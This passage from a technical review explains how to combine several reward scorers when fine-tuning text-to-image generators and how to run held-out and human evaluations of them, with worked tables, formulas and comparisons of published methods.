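GenEval is again a held-out scorer for the version trained on shapes. Training used neither GenEval's detector nor its photographs of real objects, yet the GenEval score rose by 0.113. The version trained on GenEval 2 gained only 0.072, although its training included real objects, and most of the difference came from position and counting. Training on shapes raised the GenEval 2 score by only 0.031, which is unsurprising because GenEval 2 also tests materials, patterns and actions that the shape tasks do not cover. The rise in text accuracy is harder to explain because the shape tasks contain no lettering.

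The GenEval gain alone would not show that the images had improved, because the clean, separate objects that this training encourages might simply be easier for a detector to recognise. But human annotators also preferred the trained generator's images, choosing them over the base model's 71.6% of the time (95% interval 65.9% to 77.1%) on 160 prompts from outside the shape tasks. The preference was weaker on the GenEval prompts among them, at 62.9%, with an interval that barely excludes 50%.

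The experiment covers only one generator and one training method. Training on the shapes also changed the generator's style. For one DrawBench prompt, it drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, which fits the small drops in HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic score. The shading came back when the team trained on GenEval 2 and the shapes together.

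## Training on several scorers at once

Mixing the shape tasks with GenEval 2 worked because each reward measured something the other missed. Many developers likewise combine preference models, detectors and text readers, hoping that an image that exploits one scorer's errors will lose points on another. But Hong and colleagues' mix of HPSv2 and Grounding DINO still produced oversaturated pictures. The results depend largely on which scorers are used and how training combines them.

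### Sums, ranks and Pareto fronts

The simplest way to combine scorers is a weighted sum, $r=\sum_k w_k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the score from scorer $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose a text-recognition program and an aesthetic scorer each rate four images of a shop sign from 0 to 1. Image A is typical of the base model.

| Image | Text | Looks | Sum | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.5 |
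| B | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 2 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 4 |

B has the highest sum, 0.25 above A's, although its score for looks is 0.15 lower. Training on this sum therefore pushes the generator hardest towards B. If looks counted more than one and a half times as much as text, C would come first, so what the generator learns depends on the weights.

In real training, the sum of two rewards can also rise while one of them falls. *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and then added text recognition as a second reward. Text accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.91, while GenEval fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Their sum rose from 1.59 to 1.80, and it would have risen even if GenEval had been weighted five times as heavily as text.

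Scorers also use different scales. When Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore alone, PickScore rose by 1.16 and HPSv2.1 by 0.037, so HPSv2.1 would hardly count in a raw sum of the two. Normalising the sum within each group does not fix this, and it discards information. Suppose two groups each contain two images, scored on two checks. The worse image fails both checks in each group, while the better one passes one check in the first group and both in the second. After normalisation, the better image has an advantage of 1 in both groups. GDPO, which *ReCAST* (2026) describes, normalises each reward before adding them, so the better image gets 1 in the first group and 2 in the second.

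Average rank doesn't depend on the scorers' units, and Ma and colleagues used it for their verifier ensemble. It puts C first in the example. But it ignores the size of each difference, so a tiny lead in looks counts as much as a large lead in legibility.

Pareto methods compare images without adding up their scores. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every scorer and better on at least one. C dominates A, and all three other images dominate D, but neither B nor C dominates the other. *POCA* (2026), a method for training generators to render text, reinforces the images in a group that no other image dominates, penalises the clearly worst ones and ignores the rest. It would penalise D, ignore A and reinforce both C and B, despite B's poor looks. To guarantee balanced gains, a method would need a stricter rule, such as accepting only images that dominate the base model's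 images.

Multiplying scores is another way to stop one from making up for another. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes an image model that Tencent built for WeChat, whose reward for editing a picture is

$$r_{\text{edit}}=r_P\,(0.4+0.4\,r_C+0.2\,r_Q)$$

where $r_P$ measures whether the edit follows the instruction, $r_C$ whether the rest of the picture stays the same, and $r_Q$ visual quality. A generator that returns the original picture untouched could score 0, 1 and 1. The product gives it nothing, while an equal average would give it 0.67. For ordinary text-to-image training, Tencent's team normalises four rewards separately and sets their weights by type of prompt, so that lettering counts for more on typography prompts.

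Developers can also set the reward weights after training. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) combines several generators, each trained on one reward, during sampling. A user can then change the weights without retraining.

### Five training rewards in DiffusionNFT

Some rewards need their own prompts. GenEval, for example, cannot score an image for the prompt "a watercolour of a storm". *DiffusionNFT* therefore trains in stages, first with PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, then with GenEval and text recognition on their own prompts.

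The method adds noise to finished images and trains the network to predict the direction $v$ between image and noise, as in ordinary flow matching. It first converts an image's score into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image that is average for its prompt. In one of the settings its developers use, the loss is

$$r\,\|v_\theta-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|(2v_{\text{old}}-v_\theta)-v\|^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the new network's prediction and $v_{\text{old}}$ that of the network that made the image. An image with $r=1$ acts as an ordinary training example. An image with $r=0$ trains the reflection of the new prediction about the old one, which moves the network away from that image. At $r=0.5$ the two pulls start out equal and cancel. When the developers removed the second term, rewards collapsed almost at once.

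They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on all five rewards and held out three other scorers, which they call out-of-domain. The table compares the trained model with the base model and with a Flow-GRPO version trained on PickScore alone.

| Scorer | Base model, guidance on | Flow-GRPO, PickScore only | DiffusionNFT, five rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (trained) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Text accuracy (trained) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
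| PickScore (trained) | 22.34 | 23.50 | 23.80 |
| CLIPScore (trained) | 0.285 | 0.280 | 0.293 |
| HPSv2.1 (trained) | 0.279 | 0.316 | 0.331 |
| Aesthetic | 5.36 | 5.90 | 6.01 |
| ImageReward | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.49 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.03 | 3.37 | 3.49 |

Every score rose, which didn't happen with any of the single-reward Flow-GRPO versions in the paper. But the held-out scores are little help in judging what the extra rewards contributed, because training on PickScore alone had already produced 83% of the gain on the aesthetic score, 69% on ImageReward and 74% on UnifiedReward. These shares are rough, since the two training methods differ. Combining rewards helped most clearly on GenEval and text accuracy, both of which were used in training.

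Fang and colleagues had much less success with the same base model. After adding text recognition to their Flow-GRPO runs, they added PickScore, and GenEval fell from 0.89 to 0.82 and text accuracy from 0.91 to 0.86. When they then added DeQA, the scores fell to 0.73 and 0.83. They blame conflicting gradients and conclude that mixing rewards into one number cannot scale. DiffusionNFT's scores of 0.94 and 0.91 are evidence against such a general conclusion. The scores may also have fallen because each new reward left less training for the earlier ones. When *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained on CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 and GenEval in equal parts, every method improved more slowly on each of them.

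Fang and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate teacher for each reward. One student generator then learns from whichever teacher suits the prompt, while a further teacher, trained on DeQA and PickScore, maintains image quality on all prompts. The student reached 0.93 on both GenEval and text accuracy. It also did better on scorers that none of the teachers had trained on. On UnifiedReward, for example, the base model scored 3.34, a model trained on a weighted mix of rewards scored 3.50, and the student scored 3.66.

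In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) later tested DiffusionNFT's recipe, with the same five rewards, on FLUX.2-dev, a much stronger generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the trained model's image over the base model's on only 29% of 1,000 user prompts, and GPT-5.4 did so on 40%. This was not an exact replication, because the training ran for 150 steps instead of 1,700. Still, the reward scorers were trained on much older images, so optimizing for their scores may do little for a generator that already makes better images.

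### Pareto-guided optimal transport

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, attribute reward hacking partly to setting one target for all prompts. The best score that a good picture can reach varies from prompt to prompt, and they argue that a common target pushes the scores for some prompts beyond that limit. They write the usual loss as a constant minus the weighted sum of rewards. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so it can't cause reward hacking. The difference is that maximising a sum keeps pushing scores up indefinitely, whereas training towards a target for each prompt stops once the images reach it.

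The team used four scorers: CLIPScore, HPSv2, HP (its own scorer from the study of detailed images), and ICT, a companion scorer that measures how well an image matches the prompt. Training has four steps.

1. Before training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo makes 50 images per prompt. The images that no other image dominates form that prompt's Pareto front.
2. During training, optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move the scores of new, dominated images onto the front. The cost is the squared distance between scores, and training lowers it by passing gradients back through the scorers.
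3. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o looks for signs of collapse. If it finds any, training drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. HPSv2 went at step 200 and CLIPScore at step 600.
4. From step 800, training continues with HP and ICT alone. The targets are now the generator's own images that dominate others for the same prompt.

Averages can hide images that got worse, so Ba and colleagues also count how many images score higher than the base model's on all four scorers and how many score lower on all four. The table gives these counts as percentages on PartiPrompts.

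| Training | HP wins | ICT wins | CLIPScore wins | HPSv2 wins | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 90.3 | 52.5 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Weighted sum | 56.4 | 50.8 | 46.5 | 86.0 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Average of four single-reward generators | 54.2 | 50.6 | 42.2 | 81.9 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| Pareto-guided | 85.2 | 56.4 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

Most of the weighted sum's gain was on HPSv2. The Pareto-guided version had the most images that improved on every scorer, but that was only one in six, and most of its images scored worse on CLIPScore. On roughly 1,600 prompts, the difference between 2.4% and 2.6% is about three images.

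The paper's headline result is harder to accept: 48.0% of the Pareto-guided images improved on both HP and ICT, compared with 36.2% for training on HP alone. But if 90.3% of the HP-trained images won on HP and 52.5% won on ICT, at least 42.7% must have won on both. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different images. On the same images, the lead would be at most about five percentage points, not the reported 11.8.

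Scores from models outside the training mix changed only slightly. PickScore rose from 22.74 to 22.82 with the Pareto method and fell to 22.68 with the weighted sum. People saw a larger difference. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the Pareto-guided version to the base model 76% of the time, to the weighted sum 80% of the time and to the HP-only version 61% of the time. The smaller margin over the HP-only version suggests that one good scorer was a better reward than a weighted sum of that scorer and three others. *Follow-Your-Preference++* reports something similar for inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture. Removing VQAScore, a poor guide for that task, improved an ensemble even though the remaining scorers provided fewer kinds of signal.

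### Rubrics and checks for known exploits

Ban and colleagues instead looked for the exploits directly. They started with a preference model trained on about five million votes from Arena, a site where people choose between images from two generators. They added two checklists and had a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answer both. One checks whether the image contains what was requested in the prompt, with 18 questions per prompt on average. The other checks for unrequested additions and applies only to prompts that leave little room for them.

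They trained FLUX.2-dev on these rewards, examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photographs when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. Garbled text is visible in a single image, but the drift is a matter of degree, so the judge compares the new image with the base model's image for the same prompt, in both orders, and decides which is more photographic. This check applies only when the prompt rules out a photographic style.

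A failed check acts as a veto. If $z$ is the image's normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a check fails and 0 otherwise, training uses

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

If an image has garbled text, a score of 1.5 becomes 0, but a score of −0.5 stays the same. Passing the check adds nothing to the score, so the generator cannot raise its reward just by satisfying the detector. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won against the base model.

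| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Requested content only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, with unrequested additions | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| All of these, with exploit checks as a bonus | 52.6 | 47.3 |
| All of these, with exploit checks as a veto | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Average of the weights with and without the veto | 66.0 | 57.2 |

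Treating the exploit checks as one more reward did considerable harm. Using them as a veto avoided that harm but did no better than having no exploit checks. The veto seems to have changed why images won, with more wins coming from clean text and requested content and fewer from composition. Averaging the two generators' weights gave the best result, though its lead over either generator is within the margin of error on GPT-5.4.

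Each checklist also encouraged a new fault while fixing another. The checklist for requested content led to cluttered scenes, because extra objects made the requested ones easier to recognise. When the team applied the checklist for unrequested additions to every prompt, it turned some backgrounds blank white. Training a second generator, Ideogram 4, damaged its lettering, so the team had to add a text-recognition reward. The exploit checks cover only the two exploits that somebody noticed.

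The best evidence for the recipe is human judgments on Arena's public leaderboard, where FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points. That corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with its base model. Ideogram 4 gained 20 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53% against its own base model. The study used a single random seed.

### Fewer scorers left for testing

Every scorer that developers use in training, to select checkpoints or to drop other scorers stops being held out.

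| Method | Used in training or selection | Left for testing |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | GenEval, text recognition, PickScore, CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic, ImageReward, UnifiedReward |
| Flow-OPD | GenEval, text recognition, PickScore, DeQA | Aesthetic, ImageReward, UnifiedReward, HPSv2.1, a Qwen-VL score |
| Pareto-guided optimal transport | CLIPScore, HPSv2, HP, ICT, GPT-4o | Aesthetic, PickScore, ImageReward, annotators |
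| Ban and colleagues | Arena's preference model, Qwen3.6 checklists, Gemini | GPT-5.4, Arena voters |

Gemini doesn't really belong in the third column for Ban and colleagues, because they used it to pick the best of five checkpoints on the same prompts for which they report results. Several scorers in the last column are also closely related to the ones used in training, such as the aesthetic predictor for DiffusionNFT.

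The earlier model of shared errors, with every variance set to 1, can show what this costs. If the training reward is the average of $n$ related scorers, the two shares become:

$$\frac{\text{real gain}}{\text{reward gain}}=\frac{1}{2+1/n},\qquad \frac{\text{held-out gain}}{\text{reward gain}}=\frac{2}{2+1/n}$$

Training on five scorers instead of one improves the reward, raising the share of the gain that is real from 33% to 45%. But the share measured with a related scorer left out of training rises from 67% to 91%, so the test now looks almost perfect while still showing about twice the real gain.

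A scorer whose errors are unrelated to the others' is more useful than a related one, both for training and for testing. When developers train on four related scorers, adding a fifth raises the real share only from 44% to 45%, while adding an equally noisy scorer with unrelated errors raises it to 53%. If developers instead keep the unrelated scorer out of training, they can use it to measure the true 44%, which they can't do with a related scorer.

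The argument for training on a scorer instead of saving it for testing is that users benefit from better images, not from better measurements. Ban and colleagues could train on almost all the scorers they had because thousands of strangers would vote on the results. New scorers also keep appearing, and old ones lose accuracy as generators change, so a scorer saved for later may be of little use by then.

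Most teams have no such supply of voters, and even those that do cannot poll them at every checkpoint. It is reasonable for them to give up nine points of real share in this model in order to know when to stop. Related scorers add little to a test, so they might as well go into training. Liu and colleagues kept PickScore, which is more distantly related to their latent reward model, out of training on both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Stable Diffusion XL to check whether the reward's gains carried over. If they had added PickScore to the reward, its score would probably have kept rising even as the images drifted.

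## How to run a held-out evaluation

A team that keeps PickScore out of training can still spoil it as a test, for example by releasing the checkpoint with the highest PickScore. Before training, the team therefore has to decide which scorers may influence the generator. A sound protocol has ten steps.

1. List every scorer that influences the generator. Besides the training reward, this includes any scorer that filters the training images, picks the preferred image in a pair, sets the strength of the KL penalty or chooses the checkpoint. Each of these decisions favours images that the scorer overrates.
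2. Choose held-out scorers whose underlying network, training data and purpose differ from those of the scorers on the list. For a generator trained on PickScore, ImageReward and a vision-language model that checks the details of the prompt make a better test than HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor, which both rely on CLIP.
3. Write down the main comparison before making any test images, as Bhatnagar did. Six scorers and ten checkpoints give 60 numbers to choose from, and some of them will look good by chance.
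4. Test on two sets of new prompts, one similar to the training prompts and one more general, because the damage may be much worse on one than on the other.
5. Use the same sampler, number of steps, guidance strength, resolution and starting noise for every generator. Guidance alone can turn a gain into a loss, and shared noise removes some of the random difference between two images.
6. Compare training methods at the same training reward. At equal training time, a slow method looks safer than it is.
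7. Score checkpoints from the whole run and plot transfer curves, since a decline can start well before the last checkpoint.
8. Make several images per prompt and measure how much they vary. An average of per-image scores cannot reveal repetition.
9. Subtract one generator's score from the other's for each prompt, and give a confidence interval for the average difference.
10. Have people compare the images without knowing which generator made them, because all the automatic scorers may share an error.

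### Equal rewards and repeated runs

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give a good example of steps 4, 6 and 8. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval or text recognition and ran each setting three times. From each run they took the first checkpoint to reach a fixed reward, and a setting qualified only if all three runs reached it. One rival method jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 on GenEval between two saved checkpoints, so they had to test it at 0.94 while the others were at 0.95. Saving checkpoints more often avoids this problem. It is also safer to choose the checkpoint using prompts outside the final test, because the first one to reach the target may have been lucky on the prompts used to choose it.

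The table gives the variety of images from generators that had all reached a text accuracy of 0.96. Variety is the average distance between the DreamSim vectors of 64 images per prompt. RAM is a recent method that trains a generator on its own images, weighted by their scores.

| Training | Variety on text prompts | Variety on DrawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.258 | 0.274 |
| RAM, weak penalty for drift | 0.128 | 0.245 |
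| RAM, strong penalty | 0.192 | 0.252 |
| RAM, strong penalty and variety reward | 0.224 | 0.281 |

With the weak penalty, variety halved on the text prompts but fell by only a tenth on DrawBench's general prompts. A team would have needed to test both sets to detect the large loss and see that it was much smaller on general prompts.

The last row adds a reward for variety, $-z(x)^{\top}\,\mathbb E[z(x')]$, where $z(x)$ is the DreamSim vector of an image and the average runs over the generator's other images for the same prompt. This reward is higher when an image is less like the others. DreamSim has versions built on different networks, and Passaro and colleagues measure variety with a version that none of their rewards used. They also don't count a win on any measure whose network is closely related to one in the reward. These rules are sensible, but both versions of DreamSim were trained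 to match human judgments of similarity, so they may share errors that overstate the gain in the last row. A related version of the method, which compares the generator's compressed images directly and uses no outside network, increased variety less.

For step 9, let $\Delta$ be the difference between two generators' scores on one prompt. With $n$ prompts, an approximate 95% interval for the average difference is

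$$\bar\Delta\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{\text{std}(\Delta)}{\sqrt n}$$

Suppose each generator's ImageReward scores have a standard deviation of 1 across 500 prompts. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a margin of 0.12. But both generators tend to score well on easy prompts and badly on hard ones. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of $\Delta$ is 0.63 and the margin shrinks to 0.055, with no extra images.

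This interval accounts for variation from the choice of prompts and the starting noise, but not for random variation between training runs, which can matter more. In the three weak-penalty runs above, the FID between their images and the base model's on the text prompts averaged 219, with a standard deviation of 24.

### Why choosing a checkpoint uses up a scorer

Suppose a team trains on GenEval, scores ten checkpoints with ImageReward and keeps the highest. ImageReward never touched the generator's weights, but the reported score is still too high. For checkpoint $k$, the average score is

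$$h_k=q_k+b_k+\epsilon_k$$

where $q_k$ is the true quality, $b_k$ is how much ImageReward overrates that checkpoint's style, and $\epsilon_k$ is the luck of the particular prompts and starting noise. Choosing the highest $h_k$ favours high quality, but it also favours overrated styles and good luck.

If the ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner's score will be about 0.03 too high on average. Testing the winner on new prompts with new noise removes this error but leaves $b_k$, because ImageReward will overrate the same style on any prompts. Choosing a checkpoint by its ImageReward score is best-of-10 selection, which exploits the scorer far less than training would but still makes ImageReward part of the method.

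Machine-learning researchers use a validation set for choices such as which checkpoint to report, and keep a separate test set for the final evaluation. A held-out scorer can serve either purpose, but not both. One solution is to choose checkpoints with one held-out scorer and report results from others. Another is to fix a rule that needs no held-out scorer, such as always using the last checkpoint. *PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows that rule with one exception. An older method became unstable in one experiment, so the paper uses that method's highest-scoring checkpoint from before the instability, which helped the older method rather than the paper's own.

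People can safely both choose the checkpoints and judge the final test if the prompts differ. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five generators on 3,350 carefully selected images, without a reward. They had people compare images for 128 prompts to choose checkpoints, and for 500 other prompts in the final test. Human opinion was what they wanted to improve, so choosing by it introduced no scorer's bias. Using new prompts kept lucky results on the first 128 from inflating the final result.

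### Four published protocols

*PRECISE* is a sampler for methods like Flow-GRPO, which need randomness during training. The usual random sampler adds too much noise when it takes few steps. *PRECISE* avoids most of the excess noise by holding the network's estimate of the finished image fixed within each step.

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) address a different fault in Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO is supposed to limit how much one update can change the probability of a denoising step, but they found that the limit never took effect for steps that training was making more probable. Their correction restores the limit.

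The table compares how these two teams and two others tested their generators.

| | *PRECISE* | *GRPO-Guard* | GDRO | Passaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 together | GenEval, text recognition or PickScore | GenEval or text recognition | GenEval or text recognition |
| Main held-out measures | ImageReward, UnifiedReward, aesthetic score | HPSv2, ImageReward, UnifiedReward | UnifiedReward | Variety, distance from base model |
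| Prompts for these | 2,048 held-out Pick-a-Pic prompts | Validation prompts from the PickScore task | The task's own test prompts | The task's test prompts and DrawBench |
| Checkpoints compared | Last, with one exception | Same step, similar reward | Similar reward | First to reach a set reward |
| Repeats | Three evaluation seeds, one training run | None reported | None reported | Three training runs |
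| Human study | None | 100 pairs of images | 21 people, 20 sets of images | None |

No team followed every step. Zou and colleagues chose reasonable held-out scorers, although one of them, the aesthetic predictor, relies on CLIP, as do all three of their training rewards. They turned guidance off and used the same number of sampling steps in training and testing. These are their results with ten sampling steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

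| Sampler used in training | PickScore (trained) | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance-GRPO | 22.428 | 1.350 | 0.647 | 6.620 |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.242 | 1.627 | 0.652 | 6.530 |
| CPS | 23.670 | 1.607 | 0.650 | 6.667 |
| *PRECISE* | 23.745 | 1.615 | 0.654 | 6.652 |

*PRECISE* came first on all three training rewards, but on only one of the three held-out scorers. Flow-GRPO leads on ImageReward by about two noise units, and CPS leads on the aesthetic score by about three and a half. These units reflect only variation across evaluation seeds, so a second training run could easily reverse either lead. The held-out scores also come from checkpoints with different training rewards, and there are no held-out curves that would allow a fairer comparison. The table omits the base model, so the held-out scores can be used to rank the samplers but not to measure how much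 any of them improved on the original generator. Zou and colleagues list the single training run and the lack of a human study as limitations.

*GRPO-Guard* combines its held-out scorers, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, into one "gold score". It divides a generator's score from each scorer by the base model's score and averages the three ratios, so the base model's gold score is 1.

| Training reward | Method | Task score | Gold score |
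|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| GenEval | *GRPO-Guard* | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Text recognition | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Text recognition | *GRPO-Guard* | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.1 | 1.16 |
| PickScore | *GRPO-Guard* | 23.3 | 1.20 |

The task scores in each pair nearly match, which makes the comparison fair in one important way. Because Flow-GRPO would normally have a KL penalty, the supplement to *GRPO-Guard* also reports results with one. On the text task, the penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably, and GRPO-Guard still had the higher gold score when both methods used it.

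However, the name "gold score" overstates how reliable the score is. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's scores were correct by definition because it had labelled the data. Here the gold score is an average of three fallible scorers, and it depends on ImageReward's arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every ImageReward score would cut Flow-GRPO's gain in the PickScore run from 16% to 7%.

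In that run, the gold score rose to 1.16 even though Flow-GRPO drew nearly identical faces from different starting noise and bodies with distorted proportions. HPSv2 resembles PickScore, and none of the three scorers compares one image with another. The human study could not have revealed these problems because it covered only the GenEval and text runs, where viewers favoured *GRPO-Guard* over the older methods for image quality.

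### GDRO's corrected score

Wang and colleagues tried to build the held-out check into the reported result. GDRO, their training method, learns from groups of images made in advance. They compared it with Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1 using a corrected score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r\,(\hat u-3)+0.2$$

Here $r$ is the training reward and $\hat u$ is the average of UnifiedReward's scores for prompt match, coherence and style. The formula subtracts 3 because $\hat u$ mostly falls between 3 and 4, and adds 0.2 only to make the charts easier to draw. When quality falls, $\hat u$ falls, which lowers the corrected score.

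The next table shows this score alongside the choices of the 21 people who compared images from the text task. They judged general quality, correct lettering and match to the prompt, and they could declare a tie between the three trained versions.

| Generator | Text accuracy | $\hat u$ | Corrected score | Picked for lettering | Picked for match | Picked for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
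| FLUX.1, untrained | 0.58 | 3.43 | 0.449 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 3.42 | 0.570 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier checkpoint | 0.87 | 3.40 | 0.548 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later checkpoint | 0.95 | 3.29 | 0.481 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained versions | – | – | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Flow-GRPO's text accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.95 between the two checkpoints, but the lettering column shows that viewers mostly saw no difference. They picked the later checkpoint for quality less than half as often as the earlier one.

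The corrected score ranks the earlier checkpoint above the later one, as the viewers did. It also ranks the later checkpoint above untrained FLUX.1, which viewers picked for quality four times as often. That may be defensible, because the corrected score also counts legible text, which FLUX.1 often gets wrong. But the balance between text and quality depends on the 3 that the formula subtracts. If it subtracted 2 instead, the later checkpoint would beat the earlier one. GDRO's own score is also slightly off. The formula and the published UnifiedReward scores give 0.565 instead of 0.570, but this doesn't change the ranking.

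On GenEval, one part of UnifiedReward moved the wrong way.

| Generator | GenEval | Match to prompt | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, untrained | 0.62 | 3.297 | 3.619 | 3.238 |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier checkpoint | 0.85 | 3.436 | 3.532 | 3.114 |
| Flow-GRPO, later checkpoint | 0.89 | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.086 |

The pictures lost detail until they were almost flat drawings, yet the score for matching the prompt kept rising. A GenEval prompt such as "a photo of two trains" does not specify a background, so a picture without one still matches it. Wang and colleagues therefore left the prompt-matching score out of the corrected score for GenEval. Their reasoning is sound, but changing the formula for a particular task after seeing the results makes it a weak basis for comparing methods. With general prompts that describe a whole scene, the scorer could have detected the missing detail.

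The human study is more convincing than the formula, but its 420 answers per question are not fully independent, because everyone who judges a set of images sees the same faults. If they were independent, the 25-point gap in quality between FLUX.1 and the later checkpoint would have a standard error of about 3 points. If all 21 people always agreed about a set, there would be only 20 independent answers, and the standard error would be about 13 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, so we can be fairly confident about the direction of the gap but not its size.

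### Asking people

Human studies of image generators used to be much worse. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found that only 20 had a human study. Four of those 20 stated how many ratings each image received, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

They then ran experiments on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to test what makes ratings reliable. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With vague rating labels, alpha was 0.18 for realism and 0.07 for match to the prompt. More specific questions and labels raised these to 0.39 and 0.26. The choice of raters mattered even more. Loosely screened workers rated the realism of Stable Diffusion images 3.81 out of 5 and that of real photographs 4.78.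 Workers whom the site had certified as reliable rated them 2.65 and 4.58 respectively, so careless ratings had halved the measured difference.

Otani and colleagues collected 15,000 good ratings in 30 hours at five cents each, or $750 before the site's fees.

Recent studies describe their methods in more detail. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) uses 100 prompts and three ratings per image, and hides the names of the nine generators. *FVH-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of image generators, had five raters judge 100 pairs after a practice round and balanced the order of presentation between raters. It notes that these judgments are not 1,000 independent observations. *SIPO* (2025) compares preference-trained generators on 200 varied prompts, using the same number of steps and guidance strength for each generator.

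Human evaluation is still uneven, especially for reward-trained generators. *PRECISE* has no human study, and *GRPO-Guard* does not say how many people judged its 100 pairs. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2025), which collected 2,475 comparisons from groups of 33 people, found that several well-known papers on diffusion models also leave out the number of raters.

The number of prompts usually matters more than the number of raters. Suppose the true difference between two generators varies between prompts with variance $\sigma_p^2$, and individual ratings add a variance of $\sigma_r^2$. With $n$ prompts and $m$ raters per prompt, the standard error of the average difference is

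$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_r^2/m}{n}}$$

If the variance between prompts and the variance between raters on the same prompt are both 1, five raters on each of 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.11. Spreading the same 500 ratings over 500 prompts gives 0.06. Some prompts still need several raters, to measure agreement and to keep a few people with unusual taste from deciding the result. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that reliability levelled off at four or five annotators, and that 20 prompts per skill were too few while 30 were enough. Those numbers are for comparing ways of collecting ratings, which is easier than telling two similar generators apart.

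The smaller the preference a team wants to detect, the more prompts it needs. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when there are no ties, the team needs about 47 prompts if the true win rate is 70%, about 195 if it is 60%, and about 780 if it is 55%. The human check of ThermoDPO used 30 prompts, so it could detect only a very strong preference.

It also helps to ask assessors separate questions about each quality, because a single question about overall preference could hide new defects. Startsev and colleagues had three trained assessors compare each pair of images for match to the prompt, attractiveness, complexity and freedom from defects. Their fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large won 62% of the comparisons for attractiveness and 72% for complexity, but only 41% for freedom from defects. ImageReward had risen from 1.01 to 1.12 and HPSv2 had not fallen,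 so neither score reflected the new defects.

The evaluation also needs a rule for ties. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) let people answer "same" and left those answers out of the win rate. This makes little difference when ties are rare, but it can be misleading when they are common. If one generator wins 40 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 340, its win rate is 67% without the ties and 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The second figure gives a better idea of what a user would notice.

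### A worked comparison

Suppose a team has trained a generator on GenEval and wants to know whether people prefer its images to the base model's. Before making any test images, the team decides to test the last checkpoint on 400 general prompts, with one main question about which image is better overall. Both generators make one image per prompt from the same starting noise, with the same sampler and guidance. A program randomly chooses which image goes on the left. Three people judge each pair, and the majority decides. If there is no majority, the pair counts as a tie.

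The trained generator wins on 212 prompts, loses on 148 and ties on 40. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is

$$\hat w=\frac{212+0.5\times40}{400}=0.58$$

Each prompt contributes 1, 0.5 or 0. The variance of these values is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

$$\frac{212\times1^2+40\times0.5^2}{400}-0.58^2=0.555-0.336=0.219$$

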